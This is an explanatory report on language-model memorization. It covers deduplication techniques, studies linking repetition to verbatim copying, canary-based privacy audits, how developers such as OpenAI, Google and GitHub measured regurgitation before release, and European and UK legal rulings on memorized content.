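Each time a model trains on a passage, every token in it becomes slightly more probable, and these gains compound over a long passage. If repetition raises the average token's probability from 0.8 to 0.95, the chance of producing a 50-token passage rises from about 1 in 70,000 to 1 in 13.

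### Finding exact repeats

Exact copies of whole documents are the easiest duplicates to find. Software calculates a short code, or hash, from each document's text and keeps one document per code. This misses copies of a page that differ only in the date, and a paragraph that appears in a thousand otherwise different pages.

A suffix array, the sorted index that testers also use to search for copies, can find repeated passages. It places them next to each other, so the software can compare each entry with the next in a single pass. If two neighbours begin with the same 50 tokens, the software deletes those tokens from one of the two places in the training data.

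*Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* applied this method to C4, a collection of 360 million web documents. C4's creators had already removed repeated paragraphs, but 7.18 percent of the remaining tokens belonged to repeated runs of at least 50 tokens. One 61-word sentence appeared 61,036 times.

### Finding near-duplicates

To find documents that are almost the same, software compares the short word sequences they contain. Take two ferry notices:

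- The ferry to Skye leaves at nine on Monday
- The ferry to Skye leaves at ten on Monday

Each has eight pairs of neighbouring words. Six pairs appear in both notices, and there are ten different pairs in total. The Jaccard similarity is the first number divided by the second:

6 ÷ 10 = 0.6

The software would remove one notice with a cutoff of 0.5 but keep both with a cutoff of 0.8. The result also depends on the length of the sequences, because the similarity is 0.8 for single words but only 0.25 for sequences of five words.

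A billion documents form about 500 quadrillion pairs, far too many to compare one by one. MinHash avoids this by giving every word sequence a random-looking number and keeping only the smallest number from each document. Each of the ten word pairs in the ferry notices is equally likely to have the smallest number. The notices' smallest numbers match if that word pair is one of the six they share, so the chance of a match is 0.6, the same as their Jaccard similarity. Repeating this with many numbering schemes gives each document a list of numbers called a signature.

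Locality-sensitive hashing then divides each signature into r groups of b numbers. The software compares two documents only if all the numbers agree in at least one group. For documents with similarity s, the chance of this is

1 − (1 − s^b)^r

With the settings that Lee and colleagues used, b = 20 and r = 450, the chance rises steeply just below 0.8:

| Jaccard similarity | Chance that the software compares the pair |
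|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.6% |
| 0.7 | 30% |
| 0.8 | 99.5% |
| 0.9 | Almost 100% |

Lee and colleagues then measured the edit distance between the two documents and treated them as duplicates if it was under 20 percent of the longer one's length. The ferry notices would count as duplicates by this measure, since they differ in one word out of nine, but the software would almost never get as far as comparing them. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes much the same procedure, with hashes first, then MinHash, then edit distance.

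Duplicate removal can also miss long documents that differ by only a few words. When similarity is measured by comparing 13-word sequences, changing five words spread through a 500-word document lowers its similarity to the original to 0.76. That is below the 0.8 cutoff that *SlimPajama-DC* (2023) reports for SlimPajama, a large public training set.

### The first experiments

In 2021, Lee and colleagues trained three models with 1.5 billion weights: one on the original C4, one on C4 without near-duplicates, and one on C4 without repeated 50-token runs. They generated 100,000 outputs from each without a prompt. About 1.9 percent of the first model's tokens were in passages of at least 50 tokens copied exactly from the training data, compared with 0.19 and 0.14 percent for the other two. Deduplication did not make the models worse at predicting new text.

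Deduplication did not eliminate the effect of repetition, though. When prompted with the openings of training documents, the deduplicated models still copied more often from documents that had duplicates in the original C4.

Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022) found in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* that models generating text without a prompt produced a sequence that occurred ten times in the training data about 1,000 times as often as one that occurred once. They also generated a million outputs from each of two of Lee's models. The model trained on the original C4 reproduced 1,427,212 different 400-character sequences from its training data, and the one trained on C4 with repeated runs of text removed reproduced 68,090, about one twentieth as many.

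The two studies tested the same pair of models, so they are not independent evidence that deduplication helps. The link between repetition and copying could also arise because text that occurs a thousand times on the web is often boilerplate, which may be easier to predict.

### Choosing the number of copies at random

Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) dealt with this problem in *Hubble* by setting the number of copies themselves. They collected passages from books and Wikipedia, biographies, chat logs and test questions, and randomly assigned most of them to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times in the training data. Before adding the texts, they removed 7,540 documents that already matched them. Because the assignment was random, consistent differences between texts with no copies and texts with 64 must come from the copies.

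The main experiment uses eight models, which cover every combination of size (1 billion or 8 billion weights), amount of training data (100 billion or 500 billion tokens), and whether the data included the inserted texts. The insertions made up only 0.08 percent of the smaller training set and 0.016 percent of the larger one.

More copies led to more memorization, and the larger models needed fewer copies to memorize a text. When the number of copies was the same, the models trained on 500 billion tokens memorized less on nearly every task than those trained on 100 billion. Wei and colleagues conclude that the risk depends on how common a text is relative to the whole training set, and they recommend diluting sensitive text with more data. Dilution makes sense for a private record with a fixed number of copies, but it may do little for a famous novel, because a larger collection of web pages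 will also contain more quotations from it.

The number of copies needed to produce a measurable effect depended on the test. For Wikipedia passages in the 8-billion-weight model trained on 100 billion tokens, four copies measurably raised the probability of the text, but verbatim copying did not increase until there were 16 copies. These numbers will not carry over directly to commercial models, which train on far more data. Llama 3 used 15 trillion tokens, 30 times as many as the largest Hubble models.

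Models memorized passages from popular and unpopular books about equally well when the passages had the same number of copies. The 8-billion-weight models memorized the popular ones only slightly better. This suggests that Llama 3.1 70B memorized *Harry Potter* mainly because its training data repeated the text, rather than because people write about the book so much.

Wei and colleagues also trained six smaller models, with the inserted texts appearing only during part of training. The finished model had not memorized the texts if they appeared only in the first quarter, but it memorized more if they appeared only in the last quarter than if they were spread throughout. The researchers therefore recommend placing sensitive data early in training.

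That advice is less certain than the finding about repetition. *Apertus* (2025), a report on two open models, found signs of the opposite, with passages from the first 9 trillion tokens more strongly memorized than those from the next 3 trillion. Both models were trained with Goldfish loss, which skips some tokens in each passage to discourage verbatim memorization, and this may have affected the pattern. The method worked well in tests, where neither model reproduced the inserted passages, even after 128 exposures.

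### Repeats that survive

Removing near-duplicate documents leaves many repeated passages inside documents that otherwise differ. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining*, examined a corpus after this step. Lines that occurred more than 20 times made up 11.1 percent of the text, and sentences repeated that often made up 16.7 percent. Most of the repeated passages were page templates, licences, advertisements and similar material.

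Suffix arrays could remove many of these, but developers usually split a large corpus into parts and process each one separately, so the software never compares copies in different parts. Wang and colleagues analyse a simplified case in which the software assigns C copies of a passage to N parts at random, then deletes every copy that shares a part with another. The expected number of survivors is

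C × (1 − 1/N)^(C − 1)

*Olmo 3* (2025) used 56 parts for this step. If the software followed the simplified rule, about 8.5 copies would remain of a passage that started with 10, and about 21 of a passage that started with 56. A passage with 1,000 copies would probably disappear. A rule that kept one copy in each part could leave up to 56 copies of that passage.

MinHash also removes fewer duplicates when it runs on each part of a corpus separately. *DataComp-LM* (2024) reports that one dataset's creators had deduplicated it in 16 parts, and that running MinHash over the whole dataset at once would remove another 45 percent of its documents.

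Developers don't always want to remove more duplicates. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) tested several further deduplication methods, which removed between 71.5 and 85 percent of the tokens. The resulting models were no better, so the developers left those duplicates in. That was a reasonable choice for general performance, but they were not trying to minimize regurgitation.

Near-duplicates of short passages are harder to remove. In a 100-token passage, two well-placed changes leave no run of 50 tokens in common with the original. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, tested how much such altered copies, which they call fuzzy duplicates, contribute to memorization. They further trained four small models on data containing invented 100-token passages and altered copies of them. In the two models for which they give figures, a copy with 10 tokens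 replaced had at least 60 percent of the effect of an exact copy, and a copy with half its tokens replaced had 13 to 19 percent. If deduplication leaves one exact copy of a passage and ten lightly altered ones, the model may therefore memorize it about as well as if there were seven exact copies.

The researchers then looked for altered copies in SlimPajama. They chose 100 sequences that each occurred about 1,000 times and found, on average, another 4,000 copies within 14 edits of each. Deleting repeated 50-token runs would still leave about 2,500 altered copies within 20 edits of each sequence. These are estimates from a scan of 5 percent of the data, and most text has far fewer copies than these sequences.

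Famous passages survive deduplication because many otherwise different documents quote them. MinHash keeps a review, a school essay and a fan page that all quote the same sentence from a novel, because the documents as a whole differ. Removing exact repeated runs of text also misses the quotation if it is shorter than 50 tokens. The model can then learn much of a popular chapter from overlapping quotations, even if the corpus contains the book only once.

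A model can also memorize text that has no duplicates in the corpus. Passages with only one exact occurrence accounted for 39 percent of Comma's copies, although some of them probably had near-duplicates. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) drew 20,000 memorized sequences from each of two Pythia models trained on a deduplicated version of the Pile. A model may also see a passage several times during training even if it occurs only once in the corpus. According to *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026), the shortage of good text now forces developers to go through their data several times. Kandpal and colleagues found that doubling the number of passes roughly tripled copying at every level of repetition.

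Some memorization may not show up in an ordinary test. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) cites evidence that small changes to a model's weights can bring out complex sequences that appeared only once in its training data. This matters most for developers who publish weights, since they can't control how others modify them.

### What deduplication can reveal or remove

Deduplication can create its own privacy problem, because whether one person's text stays in the training set may depend on someone else's. Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues (2023) showed in *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* that an attacker who can add material to the training data may be able to exploit this. If the attacker adds something that resembles a private record and deduplication removes it, the removal is a clue that the record was there.

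In tests on small image classifiers where deduplication deleted every copy of a duplicated image, an attack correctly identified 98 percent of the target images that were in the training data, with a false-positive rate of 0.01 percent. When deduplication kept one copy, as is common for text, a comparable attack identified 41 percent. Deduplication can also invalidate the guarantee of differential privacy, a training method that limits how much any single example can affect the model, because the usual calculation assumes that removing one person's record leaves the rest of the data unchanged. Debenedetti and colleagues still recommend deduplication because they consider leaving duplicates in much riskier.

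Another side effect, which Lee and colleagues point out, is that deleting repeated runs of text may remove an attribution but leave the text it belongs to, because attributions often repeat across documents. Open-source code could similarly lose a licence that appears at the top of thousands of files, and a model trained on the result might reproduce the code without the licence.

### How the measured rate changes

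Deduplication can lower the average rate while hardly reducing copying from the works that matter most. Larkspur, the invented model, copied 120 of 10,000 test passages. Suppose 90 came from licences and page templates and 30 from one much-quoted novel. After deduplication and retraining, it copies 5 of the first group and 28 of the second. The overall rate falls from 1.2 to 0.33 percent, but the model copies almost as many passages from the novel as before.

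The rate can also fall without any change in the model if the tester samples from a deduplicated corpus. If 100 texts occur 100 times each in a corpus of a million passages and everything else occurs once, a model that reproduces only those 100 texts has a rate of 1 percent on a random sample of the corpus. On a random sample of the deduplicated version, the same model's rate is about 0.01 percent, because each text counts once.

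A developer should therefore draw the test passages before deduplication and test the old and new models on the same ones. The sample should include passages whose duplicates the software removed, to check whether the remaining near-duplicates still cause copying. The developer should also test a separate set of passages from widely quoted works, which a random sample could easily miss.

If the developer groups passages by how often they repeat, as in stratified sampling, the count should include near-duplicates. *Mosaic Memory* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2024) found that almost 30 percent of the repeated sequences in the Pile had at least one near-duplicate with no more than four tokens replaced. Counting only exact copies would put some of these sequences in the wrong group.

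### When retraining can repair a failed gate

Before retraining, a developer can search the training data for each passage the model copied. Better deduplication is likely to help if most of these passages have dozens of exact or near copies. If most occur only once, it won't, and the developer would have to remove the works that contain them or rely on another safeguard, such as an output filter.

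Even after a particular text is removed, a model can still reproduce it if near-duplicates remain, as Liu and colleagues found when their retrained models completed up to 40 percent of the deleted passages. A developer who retrains has to run the whole release test again, since the new model may copy passages that the old one did not.

The main cost is computing time. Training a language model takes roughly

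6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

arithmetic operations. For the largest Hubble models, this is about 2.4 × 10^22. Assuming a chip that performs 400 trillion useful operations per second and rents for $2 an hour, retraining one would cost about $33,000. A model with 405 billion weights and 15 trillion training tokens, roughly the scale of the largest Llama 3.1, would need 25 million chip-hours and cost about $50 million. With 16,000 chips, it would take over two months, before any further training to turn it into a chatbot.

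The Hubble models forgot texts that appeared only in the first quarter of training, but they did so over the remaining three quarters. A developer who needed that much extra training on clean data to make an existing model forget would save little compared with retraining from scratch.

Testing the deduplication before the main training run is much cheaper. At the same assumed price, a model the size of the smallest in Hubble costs less than $1,000 to train, so a developer could train one with the duplicates and one without them and compare how much they copy. Larger models memorize text from fewer copies, so a good result would not guarantee that the full-sized model passes.

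## Release decisions in which a measured rate played a part

Developers have measured memorization in commercial generative models since at least 2018, and some have retrained a model, added a filter or withheld a model because of the results. In the cases below, no developer's account of its measurements mentions a rate, set in advance, that would have blocked release. OpenAI came closest when it aimed for zero with its image generator DALL·E 2, but it chose that target after seeing the first result.

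### DALL·E 2

While developing DALL·E 2, which it released in 2022, OpenAI deduplicated the training data and retrained in response to a measured rate of reproduction. OpenAI reported in a post about the training data that the model's internal predecessors sometimes reproduced training images exactly. To measure how often, it generated images from 50,000 captions in the training data and sorted them by their similarity to the training image with the same caption. Staff inspected the closest matches and found a few hundred true copies, a rate of less than 1 percent.

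OpenAI decided to push the rate to zero anyway. It wanted the model to create original images by default and was concerned about copyright and the privacy of people in the photographs. Nearly all the copies were simple vector graphics, and every copied image had near-duplicates in the training set. For example, one drawing of a clock appeared repeatedly with the hands at different hours.

OpenAI removed near-duplicate images, which made up almost a quarter of the training dataset. Its software sorted the images into 1,024 clusters and compared only those in the same cluster. In a trial on part of the data, this found 85 percent of duplicate pairs. Repeating the process with five different clusterings found 97 percent. OpenAI worried that losing so many images would make the model worse, but human evaluators slightly preferred the model trained on deduplicated data.

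OpenAI then repeated the 50,000-caption search on the new model and found no copies, even when it compared each output with the whole training set. By the rule of three, the rate for such captions could still be as high as 0.006 percent. The search was also an easier test than the later attack on Stable Diffusion, which targeted the most duplicated images. The repair aimed for zero copies, but OpenAI does not say whether it would have withheld DALL·E 2 if the second search had found a few.

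### MusicLM

Google held back MusicLM, a model that generates music from a written description. *MusicLM* (2023) describes an adaptation of the standard extraction test for sound. The model first generates "semantic tokens", which capture features such as rhythm and part of the melody, and then turns them into audio. The researchers tested only the first stage. They gave it a numerical summary of a training clip and up to ten seconds of the clip's semantic tokens, then compared the next five seconds of tokens it generated with those of the original.

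Fewer than 0.2 percent of the outputs matched the original exactly, even with the longest prompts. To find near-copies, the researchers counted how often each token occurred in the output and in the original, then calculated how much they would have to change one set of counts to get the other. Swapping two similar tokens counted as a smaller change than swapping two very different ones. About 1 percent of the outputs had a total change below the cutoff of 0.85.

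The researchers chose this cutoff by comparing outputs with unrelated clips, and fewer than 0.01 percent of these pairs counted as matches. This is a weak control because music repeats itself. A model given 10 seconds of an unfamiliar drum loop may predict the next five seconds correctly, but its output is unlikely to match an unrelated clip. Testing the model on clips outside its training data would have shown how much of the 1 percent was memorization. The method also ignores the order of the tokens, so two different tunes built from the same sounds could match. The closest matches were very repetitive. They had about as much variety as a sequence that uses two tokens equally often, while a typical passage had the variety of one that uses 24.

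The researchers cited the risk of misappropriating creative work, called for more research and wrote that they had "no plans to release models at this point". They were concerned about bias and cultural appropriation as well as memorization. They did not say what memorization rate would have been low enough for release.

About four months later, Yim and Manickavasagam announced in *Turn ideas into music with MusicLM* (2023) that the public could sign up to try the model in a Google app, a more limited release than publishing the weights. The app refused some prompts that named artists or asked for vocals, according to 9to5Google's *Google’s AI Test Kitchen adds ‘MusicLM’ text-to-music creator* (2023).

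*Stable Audio Open* (2024) describes a different check on a model whose weights Stability AI published. The researchers generated audio from prompts that included 11,000 chosen at random from the training data, then listened to the outputs closest to the training data. They found no copies, only similar versions of simple sounds such as a storm or a 1,000-hertz tone. The result can't be compared directly with MusicLM's, because the MusicLM test gave the model part of the original music.

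### GitHub Copilot

Nearly 300 GitHub employees tried the company's programming assistant, Copilot, in their daily work, and GitHub (2021) searched 453,780 of Copilot's Python suggestions for code from the training data. The search flagged overlaps of at least 60 "words", or about six lines of code, counting brackets and punctuation marks as words. Code that the user had already typed counted towards the 60, since Copilot might have helped write it. GitHub staff then sorted the flagged suggestions by hand.

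| Stage | Suggestions left |
|---|---|
| All Python suggestions | 453,780 |
| Flagged by the software | 473 |
| Without repeats of the same case | 185 |
| Without repetitive text, standard lists and code with one obvious form | 41 |

After removing repeats, GitHub counted 41 "recitations" among the 473 flagged Copilot suggestions. They amount to 0.009 percent of all suggestions, or one for every 10 weeks that a person used Copilot, with a 95 percent interval of 7 to 13 weeks. The percentage looks far smaller than the weekly rate because an average user received over 1,100 suggestions a week. With repeats included, GitHub estimates that about 17 percent of the flagged suggestions were recitations, which would be about 80.

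All 41 recitations came from code that appeared in at least ten files, and 35 came from code that appeared in more than a hundred. Copilot copied most often at the start of a file, where it had little of the user's code to work from. GitHub later changed Copilot to require a minimum amount of text in a file before making suggestions.

Copilot was already available as a technical preview when GitHub published these results. GitHub did not withdraw it or name a rate at which it would. It promised a tool to tell users when a suggestion matched the training data. In June 2022 it first added an option to block suggestions of 150 characters or more that match public code (GitHub, *Preview*, 2022). In August 2023 it began testing a version that shows the matching repositories and their licences (GitHub, 2023).

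Showing the source is a sensible remedy for open-source code, because a programmer who knows the licence can often comply with it. It doesn't help when the model reproduces a password or a private file, and the search covers only public repositories. According to GitHub's documentation, matches typically occur in less than 1 percent of suggestions. Comparing this with the 2021 figure of 0.009 percent doesn't show that copying has increased, because the newer figure is an upper limit on automatic matches, while the older one counts only cases that passed human review.

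By August 2023, more than a million developers had used Copilot. If a million people used it for Python every week and the rate from the trial still applied, they would receive about 100,000 recitations a week. The product had changed by then, so the real number may have been quite different.

### Planted secrets and Gmail

A developer can also plant invented secrets, called canaries, in the training data and check whether the model memorizes them. Because each secret is random, a model can't predict it from general knowledge. Any secret that the developer could have planted but left out serves as a matched control.

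*The Secret Sharer* (2018) introduced a score for this test called exposure:

1. Choose a format, such as "The random number is" followed by nine digits.
2. Pick the digits at random, add the sentence to the training data and train the model.
3. Calculate the probability that the model gives to the sentence with each possible number.
4. Rank the numbers from most to least probable and find the planted one.

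exposure = log₂(number of possible secrets) − log₂(rank of the planted secret)

There are a billion nine-digit numbers, so a planted number that ranks first has an exposure of about 30. One that ranks 1,000th has an exposure of about 20, and one in the middle of the list has an exposure of 1. When there are too many possibilities to check, testers score a random sample and fit a curve to the results.

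In *Evaluating and testing unintended memorization in neural networks*, Carlini (2019) reports that researchers planted the number 281265017 in a small collection of financial news and trained a model on it. The trained model ranked it as the most probable number, and the runner-up, which differed by one digit, was about 15 times less probable. The model would not have printed the planted number after "The random number is", because it gave 0 the highest probability as the first digit, but it completed the number correctly when given the first four digits. Exposure, which is based on the ranking, is not the probability of recovering the number, so *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) measures the two separately.

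The exposure needed for extraction also depends on the type of secret. The *Secret Sharer* researchers trained models on real Enron emails and extracted a Social Security number with an estimated exposure of 32. They could not extract a credit card number with an exposure of 36, because there are far more possible card numbers. A release gate with the same exposure limit for both would make little sense.

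Google used the method on Smart Compose, the Gmail feature that suggests how to finish a sentence. The model had trained on the personal emails of millions of users, so showing one user's private message to another would have been a serious failure. The researchers planted phrases of five or seven random words in the training data and treated the first two and last two words of each as known. They added some phrases once and others up to 10,000 times, then trained the full model on a billion sequences.

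Phrases that appeared rarely had negligible exposure. Even after 10,000 insertions, a phrase's exposure reached only 10, which puts it in the top 0.1 percent of possible phrases. With three unknown words from a vocabulary of tens of thousands, billions of other phrases would still rank above it. The researchers concluded that their extraction methods could not come close to recovering the planted text.

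Smart Compose was already available in Gmail when the researchers published this result. They explain that a developer can respond to such tests by limiting how much unique text the model sees or by adding noise during training, but they do not say which of these steps Google took. They also give no exposure score that would have led Google to withdraw the feature.

A developer who plants many canaries has to allow for chance, because the highest exposure among 1,000 canaries will be around 10 even if the model has memorized none of them. *A Note On Interpreting Canary Exposure* (2023) therefore recommends comparing the results with random guessing. The choice of canary also matters, and *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026) compares several kinds, including random tokens and real emails kept out of the training data.

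Canaries suit private records better than famous books. A developer can repeat a canary in the training data as many times as it likes, but a random phrase doesn't mimic the many partial quotations of a popular novel. The Apertus models did not reproduce planted passages, which is good evidence that their training method discourages copying, but this result does not measure how much they copy from the rest of their data.

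### Rates published with the Gemma models

Google has measured memorization in each generation of Gemma, its family of models with public weights. It uses the standard extraction test and counts both exact copies and near-copies that meet its 10 percent edit rule.

| Model | Exact copies | Effect of also counting near-copies |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1 (2024) | Similar to Google's older PaLM model | About 50% more |
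| Gemma 2 (2024) | Below 0.1% | Small increase, or none for some sources |
| Gemma 3 (2025) | Lower than in earlier Gemma models | About 24 times as many |

A release gate that counted only exact copies would miss about 96 percent of the passages found by the looser rule, which also counts near-copies, with Gemma 3, but few with Gemma 2. *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) does not explain the change. Exact copies may have become so rare that even a modest number of near-copies produced a large ratio. This is hard to check because the report gives the rates only as bars on a logarithmic chart.

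Google also searched the copied text for personal information. According to *Gemma 2* (2024), 0.00026 percent of the memorized data contained lower-severity personal information, and none contained the most serious kind. Taken literally, that is one in about 385,000 copied passages. At a memorization rate below 0.1 percent, Google would have had to test at least 385 million passages to find that many copies. It may have done so, but the percentage could also be a share of all the passages tested, in which case the share of copied passages with personal information would be at least a thousand times higher.

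For Gemma 3, the same search found no personal information in the copied text, though it covered only the passages the test extracted. The detection software ignores context and produces many false alarms, so Google thinks the resulting figures for personal data are probably too high.

Google published the weights of all three Gemma generations. In the Gemma 3 report, it acknowledges that it can't reverse such a release and says it will share models only when it is confident that the benefits significantly outweigh the foreseeable risks. The report doesn't set a maximum memorization rate. It compares Gemma 3 with earlier models and lists previous audits, including Meta's report on Llama 3. Such comparisons show whether a developer is making progress, but a release rule that required only a lower rate than the previous model's would allow the release of a model that copies far too much, as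 long as its predecessor copied more.

### VaultGemma and differential privacy

Google used differential privacy to train VaultGemma, a model with a billion weights that it published in 2025. The method's guarantee is mathematical. Imagine training the model twice, once with a particular sequence in the data and once without it. For any outcome, such as the finished model printing a phone number from that sequence, the guarantee is

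P(outcome with the sequence) ≤ e^ε × P(outcome without it) + δ

Smaller values of ε and δ give stronger protection. *VaultGemma* reports an ε of at most 2 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, for sequences of 1,024 tokens. Since e² is about 7.4, an outcome that has a one-in-a-million chance when a sequence is left out of training has at most about a 7.4-in-a-million chance when it is included. Unlike any measured extraction rate, this limit applies to every possible attack, including those not yet invented, and it still holds after the developer publishes the weights.

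Each step of the training works like this:

1. Calculate how each sequence in a large batch would change the model's weights.
2. Shrink any change that exceeds a fixed size, so that no sequence has too much influence.
3. Add the changes together with random noise.
4. Update the weights with the noisy total.

VaultGemma's training took 100,000 of these steps, with an average batch of about 518,000 sequences. Large batches help because the useful changes add up while the noise stays the same size.

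The differential privacy guarantee is much weaker for repeated text, because it treats each copy as a separate sequence. Google's data could include the same document up to seven times. For a passage that appears in seven sequences, the standard calculation raises ε from 2 to 14. The guarantee would then allow an outcome to become about 1.2 million (e¹⁴) times more likely, so a one-in-a-million outcome could become certain. A private letter that appears once is still well protected, but a paragraph quoted on hundreds of pages has no meaningful protection.

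This is a worst case, and the model did much better in practice. Google found no copies, exact or approximate, in its test, although it had detected memorization in every Gemma model trained without differential privacy. VaultGemma used the older Gemma 2 design and training data, so improvements in Gemma 3 can't explain the result. Its small size may have helped. Earlier experiments also suggest that differential privacy can work better than its guarantee. Carlini reports that it almost eliminated memorization of canaries even with settings too weak to give any formal guarantee.

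The protection made the model considerably less capable. VaultGemma scored 11 percent on a trivia test, compared with 40 percent for the Gemma 3 model of the same size. Google puts VaultGemma's overall performance at about the level of ordinary models from five years earlier. A hospital might accept that loss to protect patient records, but it is harder to justify for a general chatbot when the training text it reproduces is mostly software licences.

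A developer has to choose ε before training, because it determines how much noise to add. ε could therefore be part of a release criterion set in advance, but it would not replace a limit on regurgitation, because two models with the same ε can copy at different rates, especially if one has more repeated text in its training data.

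## What courts and regulators require

No court or regulator had given these developers a limit on regurgitation, and none of those covered below has set a maximum rate. European privacy regulators ask whether a model could reveal any one person's data. Copyright judges consider particular songs, books and photographs, and disagree about whether the model's weights matter or only the output that reaches users.

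### Personal data in a model's weights

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) doesn't apply to anonymous information. If a developer can show that a model is anonymous, the GDPR's duties no longer apply to training data the model may have absorbed.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, sets out the test for this in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). Two risks must be "insignificant" for every person whose data the developer used in training: that someone could extract the person's data directly from the model, and that the data could appear in reply to a query, whether or not the user wanted it.

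The EDPB took the word "insignificant" from earlier court judgments and does not define it numerically. Regulators have to consider every means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, given the cost, the time and the available technology. In effect, this limits how many queries they need to consider, but nobody has set that limit.

The condition covers every person, so a low average isn't enough to meet it. Suppose Larkspur, the invented model, trained on the phone numbers of a million people. It gives one woman's number in 5 percent of its replies to questions about her and never reveals anyone else's. The average rate across the million people is one in 20 million, even though her own rate is one in 20. Testing a sample of people doesn't solve the problem, because if the developer tests 10,000 of them and finds no leaks, the rule of three still allows for about 300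 people in the million whose numbers Larkspur reveals.

The EDPB lists differential privacy among the methods regulators should look for. It suits this condition better than testing a sample does, except for people whose details appear in many sequences.

Output filters can reduce only one of the two risks, since they don't stop someone who has the weights. The EDPB accepts that regulators may expect less testing of a model that only employees can use than of a public one. It wants developers to record who ran the tests, how, and what they found, along with details such as the ratio of training data to weights. It also warns that passing a test is evidence of resistance only to the attacks tested.

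A model that fails the anonymity test can still be lawful to release. The GDPR then applies to it, so the developer needs a legal basis for using the personal data, and regulators will ask whether other companies that deploy the model checked how the developer trained it.

According to PPC Land, France's privacy regulator, the CNIL, requires developers to query their own models with selected lists of requests to find out what personal data the models have retained. This may not be a strict requirement, since PPC Land also describes the guidance as recommendations. Such tests can reveal that a model has memorized something about the people the requests cover, but they are weak evidence about everyone else.

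The Council of Europe, a human rights organization separate from the EU, has been preparing guidelines that treat memorization as a data protection failure. PPC Land reports that the Council's experts think that filtering memorized text out of a model's output is ineffective.

### The European code of practice

In July 2025, the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models. Companies that sign its copyright chapter commit to appropriate and proportionate safeguards against outputs that unlawfully reproduce protected training content. They also agree to prohibit infringing uses in their terms or, for open-source models, to warn users in the documentation. The chapter sets no limit on the rate of reproduction or the length of reproduced text, so a developer that takes the required precautions could comply even if its model still copies occasionally.

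The Commission approved the code in August 2025 as a way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. Under the Act as passed in 2024, the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for these models on August 2, 2026. But signing the code doesn't settle a copyright claim. In the Suno case, the Munich court did not accept compliance with the AI Act as a defence, according to Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany* (2026).

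### The Munich rulings

GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers in Germany, has won two cases in the Munich Regional Court. In the first, decided on November 11, 2025, the judges found that OpenAI's models had memorized the lyrics of nine German songs. They treated the memorized lyrics in the weights as a reproduction and the lyrics in the models' replies as further infringement, according to Okoń's *Memorization of Copyrighted Works by AI Models Under EU Law*. They also rejected the argument that the person who writes the prompt is responsible for the copy.

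An exception in EU law allows copying for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material. According to Open Future's *GEMA v OpenAI* (2025), the Munich judges accepted that this exception covers training if it doesn't lead to memorization. A developer who relied on this reasoning would need to know whether the model had memorized each protected work.

*Lost in (incidental) memorization* argues that a language model stores statistical relationships, and that treating them as copies blurs the line between a work and the material used to produce it. The objection is reasonable when a tester has to supply much of the text to get the rest, but less convincing when a short request produces a whole lyric.

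The second ruling, on July 31, 2026, concerned Suno, an American company whose model generates music. Suno didn't dispute that it had trained the model on six well-known songs, including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young". The model reproduced them in response to relatively simple prompts, according to Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing*. The judges did their own musicological analysis and, as Conventus Law reports, did not require an exact copy. They held that the exception for text and data mining covers copies needed for the mining, such as format conversions and backups, but not songs that remain in the model.

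The court ordered Suno to stop storing the six songs in the model's parameters and to stop offering that model in Germany, according to PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250,000 euro penalty*. An output filter would presumably not satisfy the storage order, because the songs would still be in the weights. Suno could retrain without the songs and their cover versions, but it could then show only that the prompts it tested no longer produced the songs.

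Neither ruling is final. Bristows' *GEMA v Suno* (2026) notes that the OpenAI case is under appeal, and Reed Smith describes the Suno judgment as a first-instance decision that could still change.

### The London ruling

A week before the first Munich ruling, the High Court in London appeared to reach the opposite conclusion about Stable Diffusion. Getty Images, which licenses photographs, had sued the model's developer, Stability AI. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith wrote that "the Model itself does not store any of those Copyright Works", as SiliconANGLE (2025) reported.

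The two courts disagree less than this suggests, because Getty never argued that the model stored its photographs. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, Getty argued instead that the model was an "infringing copy" because creating its weights would have infringed copyright if Stability AI had done it in Britain. The judge rejected this because an infringing copy has to contain a copy of the work at some point. She therefore had no reason to weigh evidence such as the near-identical training images that researchers have extracted from Stable Diffusion. A photographer who could extract their own picture from the model might get a different result.

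According to CMS's *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the judge thought the Court of Appeal should consider the meaning of "infringing copy". If Getty's interpretation wins there, the regurgitation rate will be irrelevant to this kind of claim, because a model that never copied anything could still be an infringing copy based on what its developer trained it on. Taylor Wessing (2026), another law firm, points out that this would probably affect only the downloadable version, since the web version runs on servers outside the UK and nobody imports its weights. As of September 2026, PPC Land had found no appeal ruling in any country on whether a model contains the works it can reproduce.

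### Chatbot answers and news articles

The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, is considering its first generative AI case. The Hungarian publisher Like Company complains that Google's Gemini reused its news articles. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the judges, published a non-binding opinion on November 3, 2026, but the court has not yet ruled.

In *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2026), Advocate General Szpunar proposes a way to judge a chatbot's answers. In his view, a chatbot may repeat the facts in an article, but an answer can infringe the publisher's rights if it reuses the article's form of expression so recognizably that the reader no longer needs the original. He would hold the company responsible if such copying is inherent in its business model or if it has not taken credible and effective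 steps against it. The opinion mainly concerns articles that Gemini retrieves from the web, which is not regurgitation, but the same reasoning might extend to text that a model reproduces from its weights.

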